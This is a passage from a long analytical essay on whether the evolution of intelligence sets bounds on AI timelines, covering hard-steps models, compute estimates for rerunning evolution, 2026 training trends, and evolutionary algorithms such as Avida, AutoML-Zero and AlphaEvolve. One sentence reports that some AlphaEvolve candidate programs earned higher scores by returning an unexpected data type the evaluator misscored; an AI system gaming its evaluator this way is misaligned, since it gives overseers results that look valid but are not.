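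The dates caused that shift by ruling out very short waits. But they fit a wait of a hundred billion years about as well as one of a billion billion, so how improbable our evolution appears depends on the longest waits allowed at the start. If average waits were capped at 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than one-in-ten chance of producing intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought that cap unreasonably strict, and acknowledged that adopting SIA would reverse their result.

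*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) challenged the whole approach. It proposed that there may have been no hard steps, because often evolution could not proceed until the environment changed. People need at least half of today's oxygen level, which the air has reliably had for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. A step can also look unique when it wasn't. Early rivals may have died out without leaving fossils, or the first lineage to succeed may have left no room for others. Biologists long thought that a photosynthetic bacterium had been captured only once, by the ancestor of plants and most algae, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had captured another about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic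 *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of the second capture.

Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, granted that any single step might have waited for oxygen or something similar, but objected that it would then be a coincidence that the gaps between major steps are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. This is a fair point, but the hard-steps model predicts gaps that are equal only on average, and random waits would usually vary more than the gaps that Mills and colleagues list. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a model in which the last two steps waited for oxygen. It made fast steps more likely, but more than 60% of the weight remained on chances below one in 10^12. Mills and colleagues have shown that intelligence could arrive late without having been unlikely, which weakens Carter's argument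 but does not establish the non-hardness premise. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

### Adding luck to the cost of computation

Cotra's forecast included an "evolution anchor", an estimate that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed about 10^41 FLOP. Forecasters treat such figures as upper limits on the computation AI could require. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil used a higher limit of 10^45 FLOP and pointed out that it assumes one planet's worth of evolution is enough. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, an engineer would have to repeat the process about a million times to expect one success, which raises the limit to 10^51 FLOP. If it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, the limit becomes too high to be useful.

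Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list this correction as up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47. That upper limit in effect assumes that at least one planet in a million evolves intelligence, but the selection effect gives no reason to rule out a lower rate.

Multiplying by the number of failed planets may also overstate the computation needed, because a simulation can keep running after a planet would have run out of time. In Carter's model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, at least while that chance is small. Suppose a planet's chance is one in 10^20. With one hard step, a simulation must run about 10^20 times as long to have a good chance, which saves nothing over simulating 10^20 planets. With five hard steps, it must run only about 10,000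 times as long, and with ten, about 100 times.

The correction should also leave out luck in any stage that engineers don't need to repeat. If the origin of life was a one-in-10^20 accident and everything afterwards was routine, that accident doesn't make the task harder for an engineer who starts with a working computer.

### Which stages may still have been lucky

Without SIA, the evidence is very different for different parts of our history.

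| Stage | Evidence about extreme luck | Would AI engineers have to match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Life and the genetic code | Leaves it open | No |
| Complex cells | Leaves it open, though low oxygen may explain the delay | No |
| First nervous systems | Leaves it open, since all clever animals share them | In part |
| From simple nervous systems to animals like crows and octopuses | Counts strongly against it, unless their common ancestor had a hidden advantage | Yes |
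| From clever animals to people | Counts moderately against it | Yes |

The last stage matters most for AI among those still in doubt. Shulman and Bostrom inferred from the hard-steps model that probably no more than one hard step has occurred since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about six million years ago. But a single step would defeat the argument if it were hard enough.

Erdil went further and argued that the change from apes to people happened too quickly to have been a hard step. This argument works if the step became possible only when there were apes. If other clever mammals could also have taken it, it had been possible for longer. Suppose it first became possible 35 million years ago, when whales' brains began to grow, and that Earth had another 1.1 billion years in which it could happen. If a hard step happened in that period, it would be equally likely to happen at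 any time, so the chance of it happening in the first 35 million years is about 3%. An easy step with an average wait of 35 million years would have a 63% chance of happening that soon. Someone who initially thought a hard step ten times as likely as an easy one should end up thinking it about half as likely. This is useful evidence, but far too weak to overcome a strong prior belief in luck.

Language is the most plausible candidate for such a step. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers symbolic language as a possible bottleneck, alongside the genetic code. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how language with nested phrases could have required a particular combination of genetic variants, each useless without the others. If so, the combination would have had to arise by chance, as in the Needle problem. Other researchers think that selection built language gradually,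 as it built the eye, with each small improvement helping people communicate better. In that case the last stage was more like OneMax and didn't require extraordinary luck.

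## 2012 to 2026: What repeating evolution would cost, and what that says about dates

Even if evolution did not need extraordinary luck, the evolutionary-algorithm version of the argument still depends on the compute premise that computers will soon match evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom tested this premise by estimating how much computing power it would take to simulate the nervous systems in our evolutionary past.

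### Counting neurons

They began by leaving out most of the history of life. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, and evolving those molecules may have accounted for much of all past selection. If the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant search began less than a billion years ago. Counting only organisms with nervous systems also excludes nearly all organisms, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects.

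Counting evolution only from the first neurons may leave out something engineers need. Shulman and Bostrom mention the computer scientist Eric Baum's view that some relevant progress came earlier, because the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable way to represent candidates in an evolutionary search. Engineers would have to design such a representation, which Schützenberger's jammed programs lacked, or spend computing power on a search to find one.

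Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals, since scoring a candidate mind probably means simulating a brain. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and an ant about 250,000, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They deliberately overestimated the insect total at 10^24 by giving every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, for a total of 10^25. People hardly affect the sum, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

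The simple neuron model mentioned earlier takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Models that treat groups of neurons as units can take 100 to 1,000 times less computation, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. The electrically realistic model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, and a model that also divides each neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more, or up to about 10^10.

To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. The required computing power is therefore:

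10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. It would require a neuron model that performs one operation every thousand seconds. The copy on Bostrom's website, which carries the journal's volume and page numbers, gives the same range in two places, so a single misprint is unlikely. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the neuron models that need the least computation twice.

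The K computer provided 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a machine of the K computer's rank would reach 10^34 FLOP/s after 121 years, in about 2133, and 10^44 after 188 years, in about 2200. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of such growth would not close the gap. Reaching their own lower figure would take only about six months more than a century, but reaching the corrected one would take two decades more. They thought that buying more hardware, specialising it or running it for longer would add only a few orders of magnitude.

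### How wasteful was natural selection?

An engineer who set out to evolve intelligence could avoid much of this computation. Natural selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against constantly evolving parasites. It often selected against intelligence, because a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to make up for these disadvantages. When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that build on it.

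Evolution's search was inefficient in other ways too. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and natural selection cannot use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be much better. An engineer who noticed this could make the search explore more widely for a while, or test candidate designs on gradually harder problems.

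Scoring could also take less computation. Evolution tests an animal over its whole life, but a short test might measure a program's ability with far fewer operations than simulating a brain from birth to death. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued for such tests in 2008. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he accepted that evolution's full computing resources were far out of reach, but thought people could repeat its progress with much less. This was partly because nervous systems evolved relatively recently and partly because a fitness function could consist purely of intelligence tests.

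If such tests become harder in small steps, every small gain in ability raises the score, as every correct bit does in OneMax. Writing them is the difficult part, because they would have to separate slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones at every level between a worm and a person. They would also have to resist shortcuts like the one Fogel, Owens and Walsh's machines used with prime numbers.

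Shulman and Bostrom thought all this could plausibly save many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't say whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. The savings are hard to add up because they overlap. For example, a search that runs on abstract tests already has no parasites, so an engineer cannot count removing them as a further saving. The size of the saving also depends on the fitness landscape. The scoring rule alone makes OneMax easier to search than Needle, but nobody knows how much a better rule would help the search for a mind.

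The table shows how this uncertainty affects the dates. It starts from the K computer in 2012 and assumes tenfold growth every 6.7 years.

| Orders of magnitude saved | Date if the full search needs 10^34 FLOP/s | Date if it needs 10^44 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2133 | 2200 |
| 5 | 2099 | 2166 |
| 10 | 2066 | 2133 |
| 25 | Already possible in 2012 | 2032 |

The largest saving, 25 orders of magnitude, is plausible only if the evolved program needs far less computation than a brain. Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years takes about 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds. Dividing that total by 10^25 leaves enough to run one human-sized brain for less than four days, which is too short to raise and test a single candidate. A saving of ten orders of magnitude would leave enough for about 500 billion simulated childhoods of twenty years each.

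### Cotra's total

A machine running at 10^34 FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10^41 operations. Cotra's 2020 figure was 10^41, and Nuño Sempere quotes her calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor over that period was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^4 FLOP/s and 10^21 animals gives 10^41 operations.

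There is some basis for using a worm as the typical animal. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people.

The two estimates agree partly by coincidence. The neurons Shulman and Bostrom count also perform 10^25 FLOP/s in real time, but only under the neuron model that needs the least compute. Cotra's figure for the human brain implies about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, and applying that to all of Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would raise the total to about 3 × 10^45 FLOP. That rate is probably too high for insects, because human neurons have unusually many connections. Still, a reasonable change in one input can shift the total by several orders of magnitude.

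Cotra wanted the number for her forecast of transformative AI. She explained in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that her proxy was a single trained model. Many copies of it together would have to transform the world, but it would not have to equal people at everything. She made six estimates, which she called biological anchors, of the computation needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, the lowest was based on what a brain computes while a child grows up and had a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Three estimates based on neural networks of roughly the brain's power ranged from about 10^32 to 10^37, and evolution's total was the highest of the six.

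She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and reserved another 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. The combined forecast had a median of about 2050. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the evolution anchor alone reached even odds only around 2090 and stayed near 50% from then on, because her model limited how far algorithms and hardware could improve.

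### The cost of a world

Cotra's total includes the animals' nervous systems but not their surroundings. Sempere objected that neurons do nothing interesting without something to react to. A program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player, and a rerun of evolution likewise needs a simulated world. Sempere could not estimate the size of the error, because nobody knows how detailed that world has to be. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a supercomputer built for weather and climate simulation provides 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and simulates only the atmosphere.

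Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and an older atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside Cotra's estimate of 10^41. But a single game of Minecraft holds few creatures. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed its own environment of Minecraft's quality, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude above her estimate.

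Simulated animals can share one environment, which greatly reduces the computation needed to simulate their surroundings. Spreading 10^25 FLOP/s over the Earth's surface would provide about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, and an environment on that scale would only double Cotra's total. Cotra thought the environment was unlikely to account for most of the computation. In existing systems that played video games, running the game took roughly as much computation as running the player.

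Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and made little progress. They also noticed that an estimate based on a simplified world would no longer measure what evolution did on Earth, the one search known to have produced intelligence. It would be a guess about what a different search might need.

At the other extreme, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for simulating every molecule, since evolution acted on DNA and whole bodies. Ahuja and Schmidt get 10^60 FLOP by assuming one operation per atom per second, ten billion people of 10^28 atoms each, and a factor of a million for everything else. They think a real molecular simulation would take even more, because atoms affect one another. Shulman and Bostrom had already rejected such demands, because they thought engineers would probably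 evolve intelligence more easily in an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning than in one that copies nature as closely as possible.

### A limit from energy

Ege Erdil, whose correction for luck could add up to six orders of magnitude, also approached the total through physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, and the minimum rises in proportion to temperature. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, Erdil started from the 4 × 10^24 joules that Earth has available each year. At the temperature of the planet's surface, that would pay for about 10^45 erasures. He then reduced the number for three reasons:

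- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the minimum.
- Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy goes into evolution.

This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy a human brain or body uses per operation. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's figure and 2 × 10^40 using the body's, assuming that the average organism turns energy into computation no more efficiently than a person does.

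These figures limit how much computing organisms did, but not how much it would take to simulate them. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that a simulation can use far more energy than the process it imitates. Modeling a flame, for example, can take more energy than lighting one.

| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Energy, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
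| Nervous systems, with a nematode as the average animal | 10^41 |
| Neurons, from the cheapest model to the most detailed | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Energy, with rough allowances for waste | 10^45 |
| Every atom in people and their surroundings | 10^60 |

Most of this spread comes from disagreement about what to count, so better biological data would not remove it. Some objections come without a number. Jennifer Lin, another reviewer of Cotra's work, argued that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the neural networks of 2020 offer, including brains whose structure changes during life. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%.

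### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as an imaginary dialogue with forecasters, beginning with Moravec. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the first follows a regular trend, and people know almost nothing about the third.

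In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2010. He thought this would match a human brain and so make strong AI possible. Yudkowsky credits him with getting the hardware forecast almost exactly right, since the machines arrived in 2008. But human-level AI did not arrive with them, because nobody knew how to build it with that much computing power.

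Evolution's total has the same weakness. It measures the computation used by a search with no knowledge of how to design anything, and designers who know something will use a different amount. The essay *Biological Anchors* explains the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, he measures the moon and works out when ships will be that large. He could measure the growth of ships precisely, but spaceflight depended on rockets.

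Cotra's defenders reply that her method sets an upper limit. By the time people can afford one very expensive route to AI, somebody will probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. Even *Biological Anchors*, which expresses astonishment that anyone had estimated evolution's computation, allows that the estimate might serve as an extreme upper bound.

This reply is sound, but it means the number does not predict how much compute AI will actually need. It also does not cover Cotra's use of the number in her forecast. She gave 10% of the weight to her evolution anchor, which represented the hypothesis that human algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that use.

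Yudkowsky also pointed out that an upper limit on the computation needed is useless if the method would fail even with that much computation. He doubted that simply scaling up the AI systems of 2020 would produce minds. This objection is weaker against an estimate based on natural selection, which did produce minds. But the limit applies to engineers only if their rerun of evolution includes everything that mattered in the original and if the original result was not a fluke.

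Events since 2021 have partly supported both sides. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that no wholly new approach had replaced the existing one by early 2026, and that larger computers did bring better AI, as Cotra expected. But her dates were too late. She had expected effective computation (raw computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting the growth rates in a later version of her model moves its date for human-level AI to 2030. The largest error was in the progress of algorithms, a kind of knowledge Yudkowsky had called hard to quantify, and a more accurate count of worms in evolutionary history would not have reduced it.

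### The gap in 2026

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than 1,500 times what the K computer could do in a year, but Cotra's evolution figure is 200 trillion times larger still. Newer models may have used more than Grok 4, but even a run a hundred times as large would fall short of Cotra's figure by a factor of about 2 trillion.

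The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the low precision that AI training uses. At that rate per chip, the whole centre would need about two trillion years to perform 10^41 operations.

How fast the gap closes depends on which trend continues. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold in just under six years, which is close to the rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed. The table shows how many years of growth would be needed, starting from the size of Grok 4's training run.

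| Computation the search needs | At 5 times a year | At 2.5 times a year | At 1.49 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 6 years | 11 years | 25 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 13 years | 23 years | 54 years |
| 10^41 FLOP | 20 years | 36 years | 83 years |
| 10^45 FLOP | 26 years | 46 years | 106 years |

Counting from xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025, the row for 10^41 FLOP corresponds to about 2046, 2061 and 2108. The 2046 date is not a serious possibility because it requires compute to keep growing fivefold a year, which has depended on training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. If the cost of a run started at $100 million now and rose at that rate for twenty years, it would reach around 10^19 dollars, or roughly 100,000 times the world's annual economic output.

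Growth shows signs of slowing much sooner. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects leading systems to reach that length around 2027. Leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis that once these companies have most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

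Energy is a further obstacle to the full search. With Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per operation, 10^41 FLOP would require at least 3 × 10^22 joules even on a computer that reached Landauer's limit, and present-day chips are far less efficient than that. Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so even at the limit the search would use between 50 and 500 years of the world's present energy supply. Less precise arithmetic would need fewer erasures, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle avoid the limit. Continued improvement in chips is therefore not enough reason to expect the full search to become feasible.

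A search that saved ten orders of magnitude would need 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. People could plausibly reach that within a few decades. The compute premise therefore depends almost entirely on how much of natural selection's waste engineers can avoid, which Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate.

### A ceiling without a floor

Sempere had found the evolution anchor persuasive because he thought a search with as much computation as evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people. This suggests a way to set a latest date for human-level AI. If evolution was not lucky, engineers can supply a suitable encoding and tests, and computers can run the resulting search by a certain year, then people can build human-level AI by that year.

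Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that all those conditions will hold by 2070 should give at least a 30% chance to human-level AI being within reach by then, since a method that needs less computation can only raise the figure. If the full 10^41 FLOP turns out to be necessary, the conditions may not hold this century, or ever. That would remove one reason to expect human-level AI by a given date, but it would not be a reason to think it impossible.

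The size of evolution's search doesn't set an earliest date for human-level AI. Engineers who find a better method may need only a tiny fraction of the computation, and the evolutionary record doesn't show how small that fraction could be. Critics who cite 10^41 FLOP as proof that AI is far away and optimists who expect AI in the year computers reach that total are both making the Victorian scientist's mistake.

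The brain's computation does not set a minimum either. By the figures in *Biological Anchors*, a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and adulthood. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much. Training a machine from nothing might take more computation than a brain performs in growing up, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. It might also take less. Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed mind could run on fewer operations than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to perform a great many operations at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking their steps in turn. The reverse is not always possible, because some calculations need each result before the next step can begin.

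## 2018 to 2026: The record of artificial evolution and the claims of impossibility

Researchers have run evolutionary algorithms since the 1950s. If selection can build a brain, one might expect these algorithms to have produced some impressive software. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) searched the literature for nontrivial software that had evolved from scratch, without human help, and found none. He counted software as nontrivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

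The field's best results were optimisations, in which people supply the form of a solution and the algorithm adjusts it. These can still be useful. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* mentions controllers for finless rockets and automatic repairs to faulty software, but adds that evolved solutions tend to be limited in complexity. Yampolskiy's most extreme example is AI Programmer, a 2017 system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and just over six million to evolve one that prints "I love all humans".

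Yampolskiy considered several explanations, including incompetent programmers, badly chosen fitness functions and a mistake in Darwin's theory. He concluded that the space of working programs is too large and too discrete. A small change to a program rarely makes it slightly better, and without small improvements to guide it, the search would take far more computing power than anyone has.

Size and discreteness have different implications for the evolutionary argument. Faster machines will help if the main obstacle is a shortage of computing power, as they did with neural networks, a comparison Yampolskiy also makes. But they will hardly help if no path of small improvements exists, as in the Needle problem. Yampolskiy admits that discreteness seems to count against the evolution of animals too. It need not count against it, because genomes tolerate errors that ordinary programming languages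 do not, a difference raised in the dispute at the Wistar Institute.

The failures up to 2018 are weak evidence against the compute premise. Even if engineers could run the search with ten orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra estimates evolution used, it would have been far beyond the computers of the time, so it would have failed by 2018 whether or not it will eventually succeed.

### Evolution does not take orders

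Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, had already given a reason for the disappointment, one that more computing power would not remove. Engineers need a specific product, but evolution never has to deliver one. The cheetah's ancestors, for example, might have prospered by becoming stealthier instead of faster. Toffoli considers it a statistical fallacy to admire what evolution happened to produce and then expect equally good results on demand.

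He gives the example of evolving a camera. The fitness function has to reward useful intermediate stages in a suitable order, without rewarding objects that merely look like cameras. To write such a function, an engineer needs to know a great deal about what cameras look like and how to make them, even though the method was supposed to save the engineer the work of figuring that out.

Nature partly avoids the problem because living things set tests for one another. A tree that grows taller captures more light and leaves more offspring, so the population becomes taller. A tree must then be taller still to gain an advantage. The standard rises only as fast as the species can meet it. Toffoli suggests that arms races of this kind may cause most evolutionary change.

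His objection is more serious than Yampolskiy's for the evolutionary-algorithm version, because it is about the tests rather than the computer. Engineers can set up arms races too. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. But that contest produces good Go players, and nobody yet knows which contest would reliably produce general intelligence.

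### Rewarding the steps on the way

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues measured how much intermediate rewards matter. Their experiments used Avida, a software world in which self-copying programs compete for processing time. Each program is a loop of instructions from a set of 26 possible instructions. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying introduced random errors. Each world had room for 3,600 programs, so every new one replaced another.

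A program received extra processing time for performing logical operations on strings of 32 bits. The hardest of the nine operations, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The programs' only logical instruction was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU requires at least five NANDs, correctly combined with other instructions, and the shortest version the researchers could write was 19 instructions long. The simplest operations doubled a program's processing time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

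| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they produced more distinct programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for every operation. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so neither group could have succeeded by exhaustive search. Rewards for simpler operations made it possible to find EQU, much as partial scores make OneMax easier than Needle.

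Evolution produced EQU without improving fitness at every step. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes, 18 of them harmful. The change just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND as a separate operation and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change, EQU stopped working. The simple algorithm described earlier for OneMax discards every copy that scores worse, so it would have discarded the ancestor with this harmful change.

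Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler operations. They replied that this was the right thing to test because evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. Their reply defends Darwin's theory well, but it is less helpful to engineers, who have to find out which stages to reward. The researchers could rank their nine operations by counting NANDs, but no such count exists for the steps towards a mind. The Avida team also designed a programming language that tolerates mutations better than most. Schützenberger's programs, which jammed, had lacked both this tolerance and rewards for intermediate stages.

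### Starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve machine-learning algorithms, which are programs that improve their predictions using examples. In the main experiments, evolution began with empty programs. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. The programs were built from 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplication and sines. The researchers excluded derivatives and ready-made machine-learning components.

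Good programs are rare in this space. Even in a simplified test on data with a linear pattern, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew as tasks became harder.

In a harder test, the researchers generated data with small neural networks and searched for a program that could reproduce the results. Random search found none. Evolution found a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, which uses prediction errors to work out how to adjust each connection. The researchers had made the search easier by allowing only operations that such a network uses. Backpropagation appeared when programs had to handle many networks, such as 100 at a time. When the researchers scored programs on data from a single network, the winning program simply contained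 that network's connection strengths.

For the main experiments, the researchers removed the restriction and had the programs sort small photographs into two categories. The evolved programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 experiments. After tuning, the best one classified 84.06% of the full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network. This experiment used 10,000 processes at a time. At the reported speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, a typical five-day run would search roughly ten to forty trillion programs.

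AutoML-Zero comes close to meeting Yampolskiy's challenge. Many programmers would need an hour to write its best image classifier from basic arithmetic, and the population that produced it started with empty programs. But people chose the programs' three-part structure, the tasks and several shortcuts that made the search faster. The language also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover a deep network one layer at a time. The result weakens the claim that program space is too discrete for evolution, at least for short programs in a carefully chosen language, but a two-layer network is still far simpler than a mind.

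### When a language model proposes the changes

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that keeps selection but replaces random mutation with edits suggested by large language models. These models learn from huge collections of text and computer code. A person supplies a working program, however crude, and an evaluator that scores it. A language model reads earlier programs with their scores and suggests an edit. The evaluator scores the edited program, and promising versions go into a database that the system draws on for later suggestions.

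AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a circuit that Google had built into its next AI chips. It also described rules for managing computer memory that AlphaEvolve found in two days, whereas comparable work had taken people months.

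Other groups soon built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *TGR-EvoDAG* (Li, 2026) applied the approach to a recommendation system at the Chinese company Tencent and raised users' click rate by 0.40%. TGR-EvoDAG keeps several lines of descent alive, so a change can lower the score until other parts adapt to it. The evolution of EQU in Avida also depended on a temporary loss.

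These systems select as nature does, but their variation is not blind. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the language models as "mutation operators" with knowledge of the subject. That knowledge greatly reduces the number of trials needed. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small models and needed millions of suggestions, whereas AlphaEvolve can work with thousands and performs better when its underlying model is better.

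A language model's knowledge reduces the number of tries most when several changes help only in combination. As an invented example, suppose that a program needs six changes, each of which is one in a million possible edits, and that a language model can narrow each choice to a hundred edits. If each correct change raises the score by itself, blind search needs about six million tries and the model needs about 600. If the changes help only when all six are present, blind search needs about 10^36 tries and the model needs about 10^12.

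AlphaEvolve is therefore poor evidence for the compute premise, and it shows little about whether human intelligence was a fluke. It is better evidence for the engineering premise and for Bostrom's version of the argument, in which a programmer guides the search. But models trained on human work guided AlphaEvolve's search, so it started with knowledge produced by human intelligence.

Ordinary numerical tuning also explains some of the gains. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numbers, using 24 tests for each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat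 the run's final result. The best programs for mathematical tasks were typically only six edits away from the starting program, whereas the paths to EQU in Avida had between 51 and 721 steps.

Toffoli's difficulty with fitness functions also remains. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Some candidate programs received higher scores by returning an unexpected type of data, which the evaluator scored incorrectly.

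### Whatever can evolve can be learned

Theorists have tried to establish what evolution can achieve in principle. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In his model, an organism gives a yes-or-no response to each condition it meets, and each condition is described by n yes-or-no features. An ideal function specifies the best response to every condition. The organism's fitness is the share of conditions in which its response matches the ideal minus the share in which it doesn't, so fitness ranges from −1 to 1.

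In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant meets a limited sample of conditions. If some mutants do clearly better than their parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about as well as the parent replaces it. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process gets close to any function in the class while the numbers of generations, mutants and tests grow no faster than some fixed power of n and of the accuracy required.

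Valiant proved that simple rules such as "respond if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present" are evolvable when all combinations of features are equally common. Parity rules, which respond when an odd number of certain features are present, are not evolvable under the same condition. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all combinations, so a rule with 49 of its 50 features right has a fitness of zero, the same as a rule with none right. With 100 features, evolution faces another Needle problem with 2^100 possible rules.

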